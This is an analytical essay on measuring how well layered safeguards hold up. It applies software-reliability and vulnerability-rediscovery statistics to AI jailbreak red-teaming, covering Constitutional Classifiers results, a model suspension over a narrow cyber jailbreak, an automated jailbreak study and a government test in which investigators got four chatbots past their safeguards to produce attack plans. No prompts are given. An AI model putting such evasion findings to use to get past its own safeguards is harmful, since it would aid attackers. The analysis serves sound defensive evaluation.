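Suppose two detectors each miss 100 of the same 10,000 harmful inputs, and ten inputs get past both. The joint miss rate is 0.1%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.17%. If no input had passed both, the upper bound would still be 0.03%, three times the 0.01% expected if the detectors missed inputs independently. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests without a joint miss.

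If three layers each miss 1% of attacks, multiplying their miss rates gives one in a million, which is too low to confirm by counting. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software requires. If an operator reaches a very low figure by multiplying, the multiplication is the first thing to check.

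The analyst should also calculate the joint miss rate separately for each topic and type of disguise, in case every layer is weak on the same one.

An operator adding a layer should choose one that uses different information from the existing layers. A filter on requests, a filter on answers and a monitor that follows an account's behaviour over several days each use information that the others don't. Two filters trained on the same examples and applied to the same text are more likely to share gaps, just as repeated audits of one contract can all miss the same flaw. Aircraft designers use instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that even this doesn't guarantee independent failures, because the software behind the instruments can still contain coinciding design faults. The best test of a candidate is the share of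 the existing layers' misses that it catches, at a false positive rate the operator can accept.

These measurements go out of date whenever a layer changes. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable while making the versions more alike. The same could happen if an operator retrains two filters on the same set of discovered jailbreaks. If each filter's miss rate falls from 1% to 0.5% but the joint miss rate stays at 0.1%, separate tests will show an improvement even though the pipeline is no safer. The new adaptive search after each change therefore has to target the complete pipeline, not one filter at a time.

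## Comparing the attacker's search with the defender's

How much a defender's search for evasions achieves depends on how many flaws the system has and how long each one takes to find. People who work in security often say that a defender has to close every hole, while an attacker needs to find only one. Taken literally, this would make the defender's search almost pointless, but it leaves out both of these factors.

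### A million flaws or ten

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagines a large program like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of experts and 10 million hours of testing a year.

If a searcher takes T hours on average to find a given flaw, and finds come at random, then after h hours:

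chance of having found a given flaw = 1 − e^(−h/T)

After a year, the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of having found any particular flaw. There are a million flaws, so the attacker finds one on average. The defender has found about 10,000 flaws by then, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only about 1%.

Anderson's published figures are ten times higher, with the defender finding 100,000 flaws and having a 10% chance of finding the attacker's. Those figures would fit 100 million hours of testing, for which the formula gives about 95,000 flaws and a 9.5% chance. He also writes that the defender will find the attacker's flaw after ten years, but even at 100 million hours a year, the chance by then is 63%. Correcting the figures strengthens his argument.

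The result is very different for a system with ten flaws that each take 10,000 hours to find. An attacker with 1,000 hours again finds about one flaw on average. But a defender who spends 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years, has a 95% chance of finding each flaw. If the defender fixes the flaws they find before the attacker starts, the average number the attacker finds drops from about 1 to 0.05.

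For F flaws, an attacker with a hours and a defender who has already searched for d hours and fixed every find, the formula is:

expected usable finds = F × (1 − e^(−a/T)) × e^(−d/T)

The table applies it to an attacker with 1,000 hours and a review of 30,000 hours.

| Flaws | Hours to find each | Attacker's expected finds without review | Flaws the review finds | Attacker's expected finds after review | Review hours needed to find 95% |
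|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1.0 | 30 | 0.97 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1.0 | 30 | 1.0 | 3 billion |

The number of flaws a review finds is therefore a poor measure of how much it reduces risk. In the lower two rows, the review finds three times as many flaws as in the top row, yet it barely reduces the attacker's chances. The rate of early finds can't be used to tell the rows apart, since it is about one per 1,000 hours in all of them. An analyst has to look instead at whether finds become rarer as the search continues, or whether separate searchers keep finding the same flaws.

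Real systems contain both easy and hard flaws. If one system had the ten easy flaws and the million hard ones, the attacker would expect to find about two flaws without a review and 1.05 after it. The first review would roughly halve the risk, but further review would reduce it very little.

Anderson considers three ways the defender might escape this disadvantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find one, which 100 volunteers could share, but this is still far less than the defender needs. A single fix might also remove many flaws, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a working application) prevents a whole class of errors. Or designers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs, which would move it from the bottom row of the table to the top. Anderson thought this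 unlikely for mass-market software because it would make applications harder to develop.

### Whether flaws run out

If a program has few security flaws, reports of new ones should become rarer as people find and fix them. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a US government database of published security flaws. He examined four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51, and found no convincing downward trend in any. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

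The fastest depletion Rescorla could get from the data was a half-life of about 2.5 years, without correcting for a bias that exaggerates depletion. The data were also consistent with no depletion. But the samples were small and noisy, so failing to find a trend in them is only weak evidence that none exists. Rescorla also had no measure of how hard people were searching, so a growing number of searchers could have hidden a real decline.

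Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), did find a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They used the project's complete history of code changes to determine when each of 140 vulnerabilities entered the system. The version with which the study began already contained 87 of them. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second.

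The decline was slow. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to come to light. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models and found one that fitted acceptably. Under that model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. In a note added to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment reports that the larger dataset showed depletion starting later and proceeding more slowly than he had first estimated.

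Ozment and Schechter, like Rescorla, couldn't measure how much effort went into finding flaws, and reports would also have fallen if people had lost interest in old code. They chose OpenBSD partly because a security-conscious project was a good place to look for improvement. The result is therefore good evidence that sustained work can deplete flaws, but not that it usually does.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both programs. The last few versions may look more secure than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws. Newly written code showed no steady improvement, so developers kept adding flaws while others fixed old ones. Operators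 of AI services also keep changing their models and filters, so a falling rate of discovered evasions in one version is weak evidence about the next.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The overlap between separate searches also indicates how many flaws there are. Suppose one red team finds 20 evasions and another, working separately, finds ten, of which five are the same. The first team found half of what the second team found, so it may have found about half of everything, which suggests a total of 40. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations:

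estimated total = finds by team A × finds by team B / finds in common

The teams have found 25 different evasions between them, which leaves about 15 still to be found. If they had only one in common, the estimated total would be 200. With none in common, the method gives no upper limit.

The estimate is usually too low when some evasions are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The estimate also requires a rule for deciding when two evasions are the same. For software, Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws as one if people had found them within a few days of each other.

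Two studies from 2017 measured how often separate groups find the same software flaws, and got rather different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), written for the US research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. All of them relied on flaws that had no public fix when they were found. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

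*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software developers and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The study's first version had put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and colleagues lowered their rates for Chrome and Firefox after finding that many apparent duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

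Much of the remaining gap comes from the different kinds of flaws in the two samples. The Intercept (2017) describes RAND's sample as exploits for the "gray market", where firms sell them privately. Skilled researchers had selected those flaws because they could build working exploits from them, and such flaws may be harder to find than the average bug. Herr and colleagues studied popular software, where rewards can attract many people to the same code.

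The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a flaw as found by others only once it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of stockpiling worry more about rivals who find a flaw and keep quiet, but RAND's data don't include those discoveries. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the developer, so they also missed anyone who found a flaw and never reported it.

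The rediscovery rate also depends on the period over which it is measured. RAND's rate was below 1% for the first 90 days, according to Lawfare, and 40% over the full 14 years, according to CyberScoop. Herr and colleagues' rates don't refer to a fixed period. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, perhaps because people were using similar methods on the same new code. People also have less reason to report a flaw once a fix is available, which may explain some of the early concentration.

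Both studies fit the idea that large programs have many flaws, though fewer or easier ones than in Anderson's example. His defender has a 1% chance of finding the attacker's flaw in a year, compared with RAND's figure of 5.7%. Outsiders searching at RAND's rate would need about 51 years to find 95% of the flaws if all were equally hard to find, and longer to find the hard ones if they were not.

Herr, Ablon and colleagues note in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that a low overlap may mean either that flaws are dense or that they are hard to find, so it has to be interpreted alongside the number of finds. If two teams make many finds with little overlap, there are probably many more flaws, but if each makes only one or two, the system may have just a few obscure ones.

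Rescorla's model assumes that different people's discoveries are mostly independent. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, a critic told Rescorla that long experience suggested the opposite, and Rescorla replied that the question was open. The later rates show that overlap is common enough to matter, but most of the recorded flaws had only one finder.

### The defender's advantages

So far the formula has treated an hour of the defender's time as equal to an hour of the attacker's. The defender may have source code, classifier scores and records of earlier attacks, which can make each hour more productive. If these made the defender ten times as productive, the review in the ten-flaw example would take 3,000 hours instead of 30,000. Even at that rate, finding 95% of a million flaws would take 300 million hours.

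Defenders can also test in private, while an attacker who tests against a hosted service leaves a record of every failure and risks being banned, as calculated earlier. The operator can use those records to see what the attacker is looking for and search there first. Attackers who can practise on a copy avoid both the records and the bans.

After finding a flaw, the attacker usually has to complete further steps, and each one gives the defender another chance to notice. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of detecting each, the attacker completes all five unnoticed about a third of the time. At this stage the saying works in reverse, because the defender may need to notice only one step. This advantage depends on someone watching who can respond before the attacker finishes.

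Some of these further steps are easy for skilled attackers. Ablon and Bogart found that researchers needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once they had an exploitable flaw. An attacker who wants a language model's help with a weapon may need much longer, because even after getting a useful answer they must still obtain materials and carry out the instructions.

Defenders can also fix a flaw once and deny it to every attacker. For software on other people's machines, this takes time, and publishing the fix tells attackers where to look. Rescorla compared the harm from disclosing a flaw with the harm from keeping quiet about it. Let p be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_priv the harm while only a few attackers know about it, and C_pub the harm after it becomes public. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if:

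p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If a flaw had a 10% chance of being rediscovered, disclosing it would be worthwhile only if secret attacks did more than nine times as much harm as public ones. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually did less harm, so he doubted that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort.

The calculation changes if the defender can fix a flaw without revealing it, as Rescorla acknowledged. The operator of a hosted AI service can update a filter for every customer at once and need not describe the evasion that prompted the change. C_pub is then small, and fixing the flaw is worthwhile even when rediscovery is unlikely. A developer who has released a model's weights can't force everyone to update, because people can keep using the old copy.

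### When searching becomes cheap

If AI agents can search for flaws, an hour's worth of searching costs less for both the attacker and the defender. Suppose automation multiplies both sides' productivity by k, so that a becomes k × a and d becomes k × d in the formula. The table keeps the attacker's 1,000 hours and the defender's 30,000, and still assumes that the defender searches first and fixes every flaw it finds.

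| Increase in productivity | Attacker's finds, 10 flaws | Attacker's finds, 1,000 flaws | Attacker's finds, 1 million flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | almost 0 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 100 times | almost 0 | 4.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | almost 0 | almost 0 | 970 |

More productive search helps the defender immediately when there are few flaws, and helps the attacker throughout the table when there are a million. In the middle case, it helps the attacker at first and the defender later. As long as the attacker's search is short compared with T, the attacker's finds peak at k = T/d, when the defender has a 63% chance of finding each flaw. With 1,000 flaws, the attacker's finds peak at about 12, after a 33-fold increase in productivity.

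Which side becomes more productive first matters just as much. In the middle case, the attacker's expected finds would fall from 0.97 to 0.05 if only the defender became 100 times more productive, and rise to about 92 if only the attacker did. A company that develops a new model can use it to search its own systems before release, but other defenders can do the same only if the company gives them early access.

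In December 2025, Anthropic published a test of AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The benchmark had 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The ten models tested produced working exploits for 207 of them, worth about $550 million in simulation. Published accounts of the original thefts could have helped the models, so a second test, on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, is better evidence of their ability to find new ones.

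In that test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694. The GPT-5 agent's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw found. An attacker would barely have covered the cost of running the model. But two flaws are too few for a reliable average, and both models are now old. If the cost per flaw fell by 90%, an attacker could profit from contracts that hold a tenth as much money.

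The same prices can favour a defender. An attacker who searches at random also has to pay to scan the contracts without a flaw, while an owner pays about $1.22 to scan one contract. The owner has to scan it before deployment, though, because the code may be difficult to change afterwards. Attackers can also choose the contracts that hold the most money and spend more on each. A clean scan doesn't prove that a contract is safe, since thieves have robbed contracts that had passed audits.

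If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. A defender's scan would then remove more of the flaws attackers are likely to find than the rediscovery rates from 2017 suggest. The scan would give less protection against an attacker with a better model or a different method. An operator can test this by having separate teams search with different tools and measuring how much their findings overlap.

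Finding flaws faster helps the defender only if someone fixes them. Anderson expected the defender in his example to send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would start to ignore them. If an automated search finds 100 evasions a month and engineers can fix 20, attackers can still use the other 80, unless retraining a filter blocks many of them at once.

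## Reading a red-team result that found little

When a red team searches for weeks and finds no evasion, engineers have nothing to fix, and analysts can't use the overlap between testers' finds to estimate how many evasions remain. Analysts can still use the hours searched to put an upper bound on how often similar searchers should expect to succeed. That bound is usually higher than a phrase like "thousands of hours of testing" suggests.

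### What clean hours rule out

Suppose a team's breaks come at random, at an average rate of r per hour of searching, so that the chance of T clean hours is e^(−rT). The rule of three then applies to hours as it does to tests:

95% upper bound on r = 3 / T

A red team that spends 3,000 hours without finding a break can therefore rule out a rate above one break per 1,000 hours. If it had found one break in that time, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the bound would rise to one break per 630 hours.

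An operator usually wants to know how long the system will go on resisting. Littlewood and Strigini answered the same question for safety-critical software in 1993. Suppose the analyst has no prior view about r and treats all values as equally likely. After T clean hours, the probability density of r is T × e^(−rT). Averaging the chance of t more clean hours, e^(−rt), over that density gives:

chance of t more clean hours = T / (T + t)

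After 3,000 clean hours, the chance of another 3,000 is therefore only even. It falls quickly if attackers search for much longer than the red team did:

| Further hours of searching | Chance that they are all clean |
|---|---|
| 300 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 9% |
| 300,000 | 1% |

The last row could describe 10,000 people each spending 30 hours on a popular service. An analyst with good independent reasons to expect a low rate can justify better odds. For example, a starting density proportional to 1/√r, which favours low rates, gives a 71% chance of another 3,000 clean hours and a 10% chance of 300,000.

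### Whose hours they were

Both formulas treat every hour as equally productive, but an attacker who learns from failures gets better with time. Suppose nobody can break a system in their first 40 hours, and after that each person finds a break about once per 100 hours. Then 300 testers who spend ten hours each will find nothing, while 30 testers who spend 100 hours each can expect to find 18 breaks. Both red teams worked 3,000 hours in total, so a report should also give the longest time any one person or team spent.

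A red team's skill can matter more than the hours it spends. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Between two models released about six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from minutes to several hours. If a specialist team needs ten hours on average, it has a 5% chance of finding nothing in 30. Thirty hours in which that team finds nothing are therefore better evidence about skilled attackers than 3,000 from people who would never have succeeded.

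The reward affects how hard testers try. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and the prize is $15,000, the work pays $15 an hour. A skilled tester may give up early at that rate, while an attacker who wants the answer rather than the prize may keep searching.

The scope of the test also limits the conclusion. Failing to find jailbreaks for biology questions is little evidence about cyber attacks, and a team that looks for universal jailbreaks may ignore narrow ones. Each hour without a successful attack is stronger evidence if the testers had more access than an attacker would have, such as classifier scores or freedom from account bans.

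### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams do find some flaws, an analyst can use the overlap formula from the previous section, known as capture-recapture. If the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so an estimated five remain unseen. These are small counts, and the usual approximation gives a 95% range for the total of about 25 to 36.

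Teams that use the same methods tend to find the same flaws, which can make the estimate too low, just as a mix of easy and hard flaws can. Suppose the system has 60 flaws, but both teams use the same tools, which can reach only 30 of them. If the first team finds 20 of those 30 and the second finds 15, they can expect to have 10 in common. Together they have then found 25 flaws, and the estimate is again 30, which implies that five remain when 35 actually do.

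If the first two teams spent more hours with the same tools, their lists would become more alike and the estimate would converge on the wrong total. A third team using a different method can reveal the error. If it finds 12 flaws and only five are among the 25 already known, comparing the two lists gives an estimated total of 25 × 12 / 5 = 60 flaws.

Capture-recapture can't estimate how many universal jailbreaks exist if nobody has found one, but it can still be useful for narrow ones.

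### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains filters called Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. They also refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests and required 23.7% more computing. The 4.4% is an average over different attacks, and a single harmful answer is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

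The best-known red-team figure comes from a different version of the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 405 people were invited to attack an early prototype, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper estimates from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

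That prototype refused many more requests than the later version that scored 4.4%, so the fact that red-teamers found little in it is weak evidence about the later version. The effort also averaged only about 12 hours per person invited, whereas Clymer and colleagues' novice attackers spend more than two weeks.

The finding of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on the standard for success. No report contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and none contained more than six answers in similar detail. But the testers did extract some harmful information, which might be enough for an attacker who needed only one of those answers.

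The researchers traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the service, which could send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. An attacker could have exploited this fault, although it isn't evidence against the classifier. If the analyst counts it as a break, the upper bound for the whole service rises from one per 1,600 hours to one per 1,000.

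In a later public challenge, participants found one universal jailbreak. If the odds of a break were even, finding one after a clean test is unsurprising. But the system in the challenge was probably less strict than the prototype, so the result isn't a fair test of Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

Anthropic's next generation of classifiers evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Red teams spent 1,700 hours testing the system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it adds about 1% to computing costs.

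| System and type of break | Hours | Breaks found | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, universal jailbreak | 4,720 (estimated) | 0 | 1 per 1,600 hours |
| Next generation, universal jailbreak | 1,700 | 0 | 1 per 570 hours |
| Next generation, high-risk vulnerability | 1,700 | 1 | 1 per 360 hours |

People spent less time attacking the newer system, so it has the weaker guarantee against universal jailbreaks if we compare hours alone. It may still be the more robust of the two, because judging requests and answers together cut the number of successful attempts by human testers by more than half.

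Anthropic also reports the single find as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, the lowest of any technique it has evaluated. But 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours averages one every 31 seconds, so many were probably small variations on the previous attempt rather than independent tests.

The red teams' experience is further evidence that jailbreaks make models less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, some jailbreaks lowered the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it less, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

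### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own teams tested those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). "Thousands" is too vague to give a precise bound on how often testers would find one. If it means 2,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one per 670 hours, and if it means 9,000, one per 3,000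 hours. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak and that narrow jailbreaks already existed.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

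This is consistent with the red-team result. Hours of searching without finding a universal jailbreak limit how easy universal jailbreaks can be to find, but don't show how many narrow ones exist. The more important question was whether the narrow jailbreak gave people anything new. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

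The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

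The 99% applies only to a technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to block, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier would catch a new one. Even the known technique may get through if someone retries it often enough.

As of 30 June, nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and Anthropic had started a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks. The hours these researchers spend searching will be useful evidence only if someone records them, along with any changes to the safeguards. For example, Anthropic has since retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless requests, so earlier hours of biology testing that found nothing are evidence about the older, stricter classifier.

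### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawal

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It believes every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. According to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that losing them would hurt defenders while adversaries were advancing.

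Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but there is a reasonable case for a temporary suspension. When a report first arrives, nobody can be sure how far the method extends. Anthropic, Amazon and the government took about two weeks to review the evidence. The abilities that the safeguards restricted were also serious. A US official told AP that a Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, though this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly.

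Let q be the chance that a newly reported jailbreak unlocks dangerous abilities, H the harm expected from those abilities while investigators check, and C the cost of suspending the model. Suspension is worthwhile if:

q × H > C

For example, suspending a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm would be worthwhile if it cost less than the expected harm of $100 million. That cost includes the value of finding the flaws that defenders would have found with the model. If a monitoring team could detect and stop misuse quickly, the harm would be smaller and the case for suspension weaker.

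The balance changes as evidence comes in. Once weaker models had reproduced Amazon's results, q was much lower, and the report gave little reason to keep Fable 5 offline. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, but anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. Briefly suspending a model to check a credible report is therefore easier to defend than withdrawing it until it has no narrow jailbreaks, which no developer knows how to achieve.

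Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale to make such decisions more consistent. It has five levels and scores a jailbreak on four criteria, which correspond roughly to parts of a risk estimate:

| Criterion | Part of the risk estimate |
|---|---|
| How far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Additional harm per success |
| How many different tasks it works on | Share of harmful goals within reach |
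| How little effort an attack takes once someone has the method | Attempts and skill needed per success |
| How easily attackers can obtain the method | Number of people who can use it |

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level regardless of the other criteria. The jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably be at that level if Anthropic's comparison is right. For any other jailbreak, the four scores are added together. This is a crude way of multiplying the factors, since each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

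Anthropic allows reviewers to raise the resulting level but never to lower it. This prevents a developer from playing down a jailbreak of its own model by lowering the level at review, but the developer could still give low scores to begin with. Because the scoring compares a jailbreak with existing tools, its severity can also fall without any fix when other models catch up.

### Low rates and high counts

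An automated study found hundreds of harmful answers from the same model in which red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak after thousands of hours. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests. Another language model wrote the attacks, without help from a human expert. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that it was.

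Only two of the four kinds of attack ran in full against all three models, so the matched runs in the table include just those two. The rates over all runs are calculated from Franco's counts.

| Model | Harmful answers, matched runs | Rate | Harmful answers, all runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 426 of 15,652 | 2.72% | 620 of 66,374 | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 902 of 15,652 | 5.76% | 1,315 of 66,954 | 1.96% |
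| Fable 5.1 | 1,282 of 15,652 | 8.19% | 1,282 of 15,652 | 8.19% |

Including all runs increases the count for Fable 5 but cuts its rate by about two-thirds. The additional runs included 46,956 attempts with fixed disguises, of which 17 worked. Testers can therefore make a model look safer by adding attacks that rarely succeed, even though each success adds to what an attacker could use. Comparing counts alone can also mislead. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 have similar counts (1,315 and 1,282), but Opus 4.8 faced more than four times as many attempts, so the counts don't show that the two models are about equally robust.

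These results are consistent with there being no universal jailbreak. The most effective kind of attack succeeded on 5% of requests against Fable 5, while a universal jailbreak would have to work on most of them. But even a low success rate can produce many harmful answers on a popular service. At 2.72%, a million such attacks would produce about 27,000 harmful answers. An "attack" here can be a whole search with several prompts, so this is not a rate per message.

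It is less clear how much harm those answers could do, because the requests ranged from insults to malware. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic had concentrated its safeguards, Fable 5 gave harmful answers in 0.28% of matched attacks, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 figure comes from four harmful answers in about 1,450 attacks, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6% if the attacks were independent.

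Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. It gave a non-empty response to 56% of the matched attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only attacks that got a response, those that used earlier answers to guide their search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty response still protects the operator, so the lower overall rate is real, but it would be a poor guide to risk if the operator later made the model more willing to reply.

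The rates also depend on how many judges must agree. Fable 5's rate would be 0.82% if all five had to agree and 4.45% if one were enough. The panel saw only answers that an earlier automated check had flagged, so it couldn't catch any that the check missed. Nobody has checked a large sample of the main results by hand. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference from Fable 5. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a new version is at least as robust as the last.

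### Four platforms, under 12 hours each

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026 without telling the companies, and published the results on 18 November. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Safeguards activated on all four platforms, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

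If the four tests are comparable, four successes in at most 48 hours imply a rate of at least one per 35 hours, with 95% confidence. This rate is far above the upper bounds from Anthropic's red teams, but the investigators needed only enough information for one plan per platform, which is much less than a universal jailbreak. They probably also tested a Claude model earlier than Fable 5, which came out in June.

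GAO conceded several limits. The tests covered the versions available at the time and were too few for statistical significance. The platforms were given different scenarios, so the results can't be used to rank the platforms. The time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. It didn't test every instruction, and some answers contained errors.

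The most important gap is that nobody tried the same task without AI. Anthropic objected that the tests therefore couldn't measure how much the models had added to an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope. The results are strong evidence that people could get past the safeguards in a day or two of work, but much weaker evidence about how much this increased the risk of an attack.

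OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. The company also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this result. The replay also tested only requests chosen for the older model, and a real attacker would adapt their requests to the new one.

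FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged three of ChatGPT's original responses to have fallen short of its policies. If those three were among the 325 responses, the failure rate was just under 1% per response. That rate is low, but GAO's investigators needed only a few useful answers. One of the four companies told GAO that the responses to more than 300 prompts were about a third harmless answers, a third refusals and a third attempts to steer the user towards something safer. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the safeguards had still failed, because "we got the nefarious information that we were after".

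Google said the tests involved earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that it applies different moderation policies to different users, and that it treated GAO's paid US accounts as lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, GAO's result for Grok may not apply to those other accounts, but an attacker could also pay for a US account.

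GAO withheld its prompts and methods so that others couldn't copy them. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Without that detail, a company can improve its safeguards in general but can't check whether it has closed the gaps that GAO's investigators used.

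## Learning from audited systems that were exploited

Outsiders can rarely check a red-team result against later attacks, because people who misuse a language model seldom publish what they did. Attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, are much better documented. The code is usually public, most projects publish their audit reports, and anyone can see transfers of stolen money on the blockchain. Outsiders can therefore often find out whether auditors had reviewed the code containing the flaw that an attacker later used.

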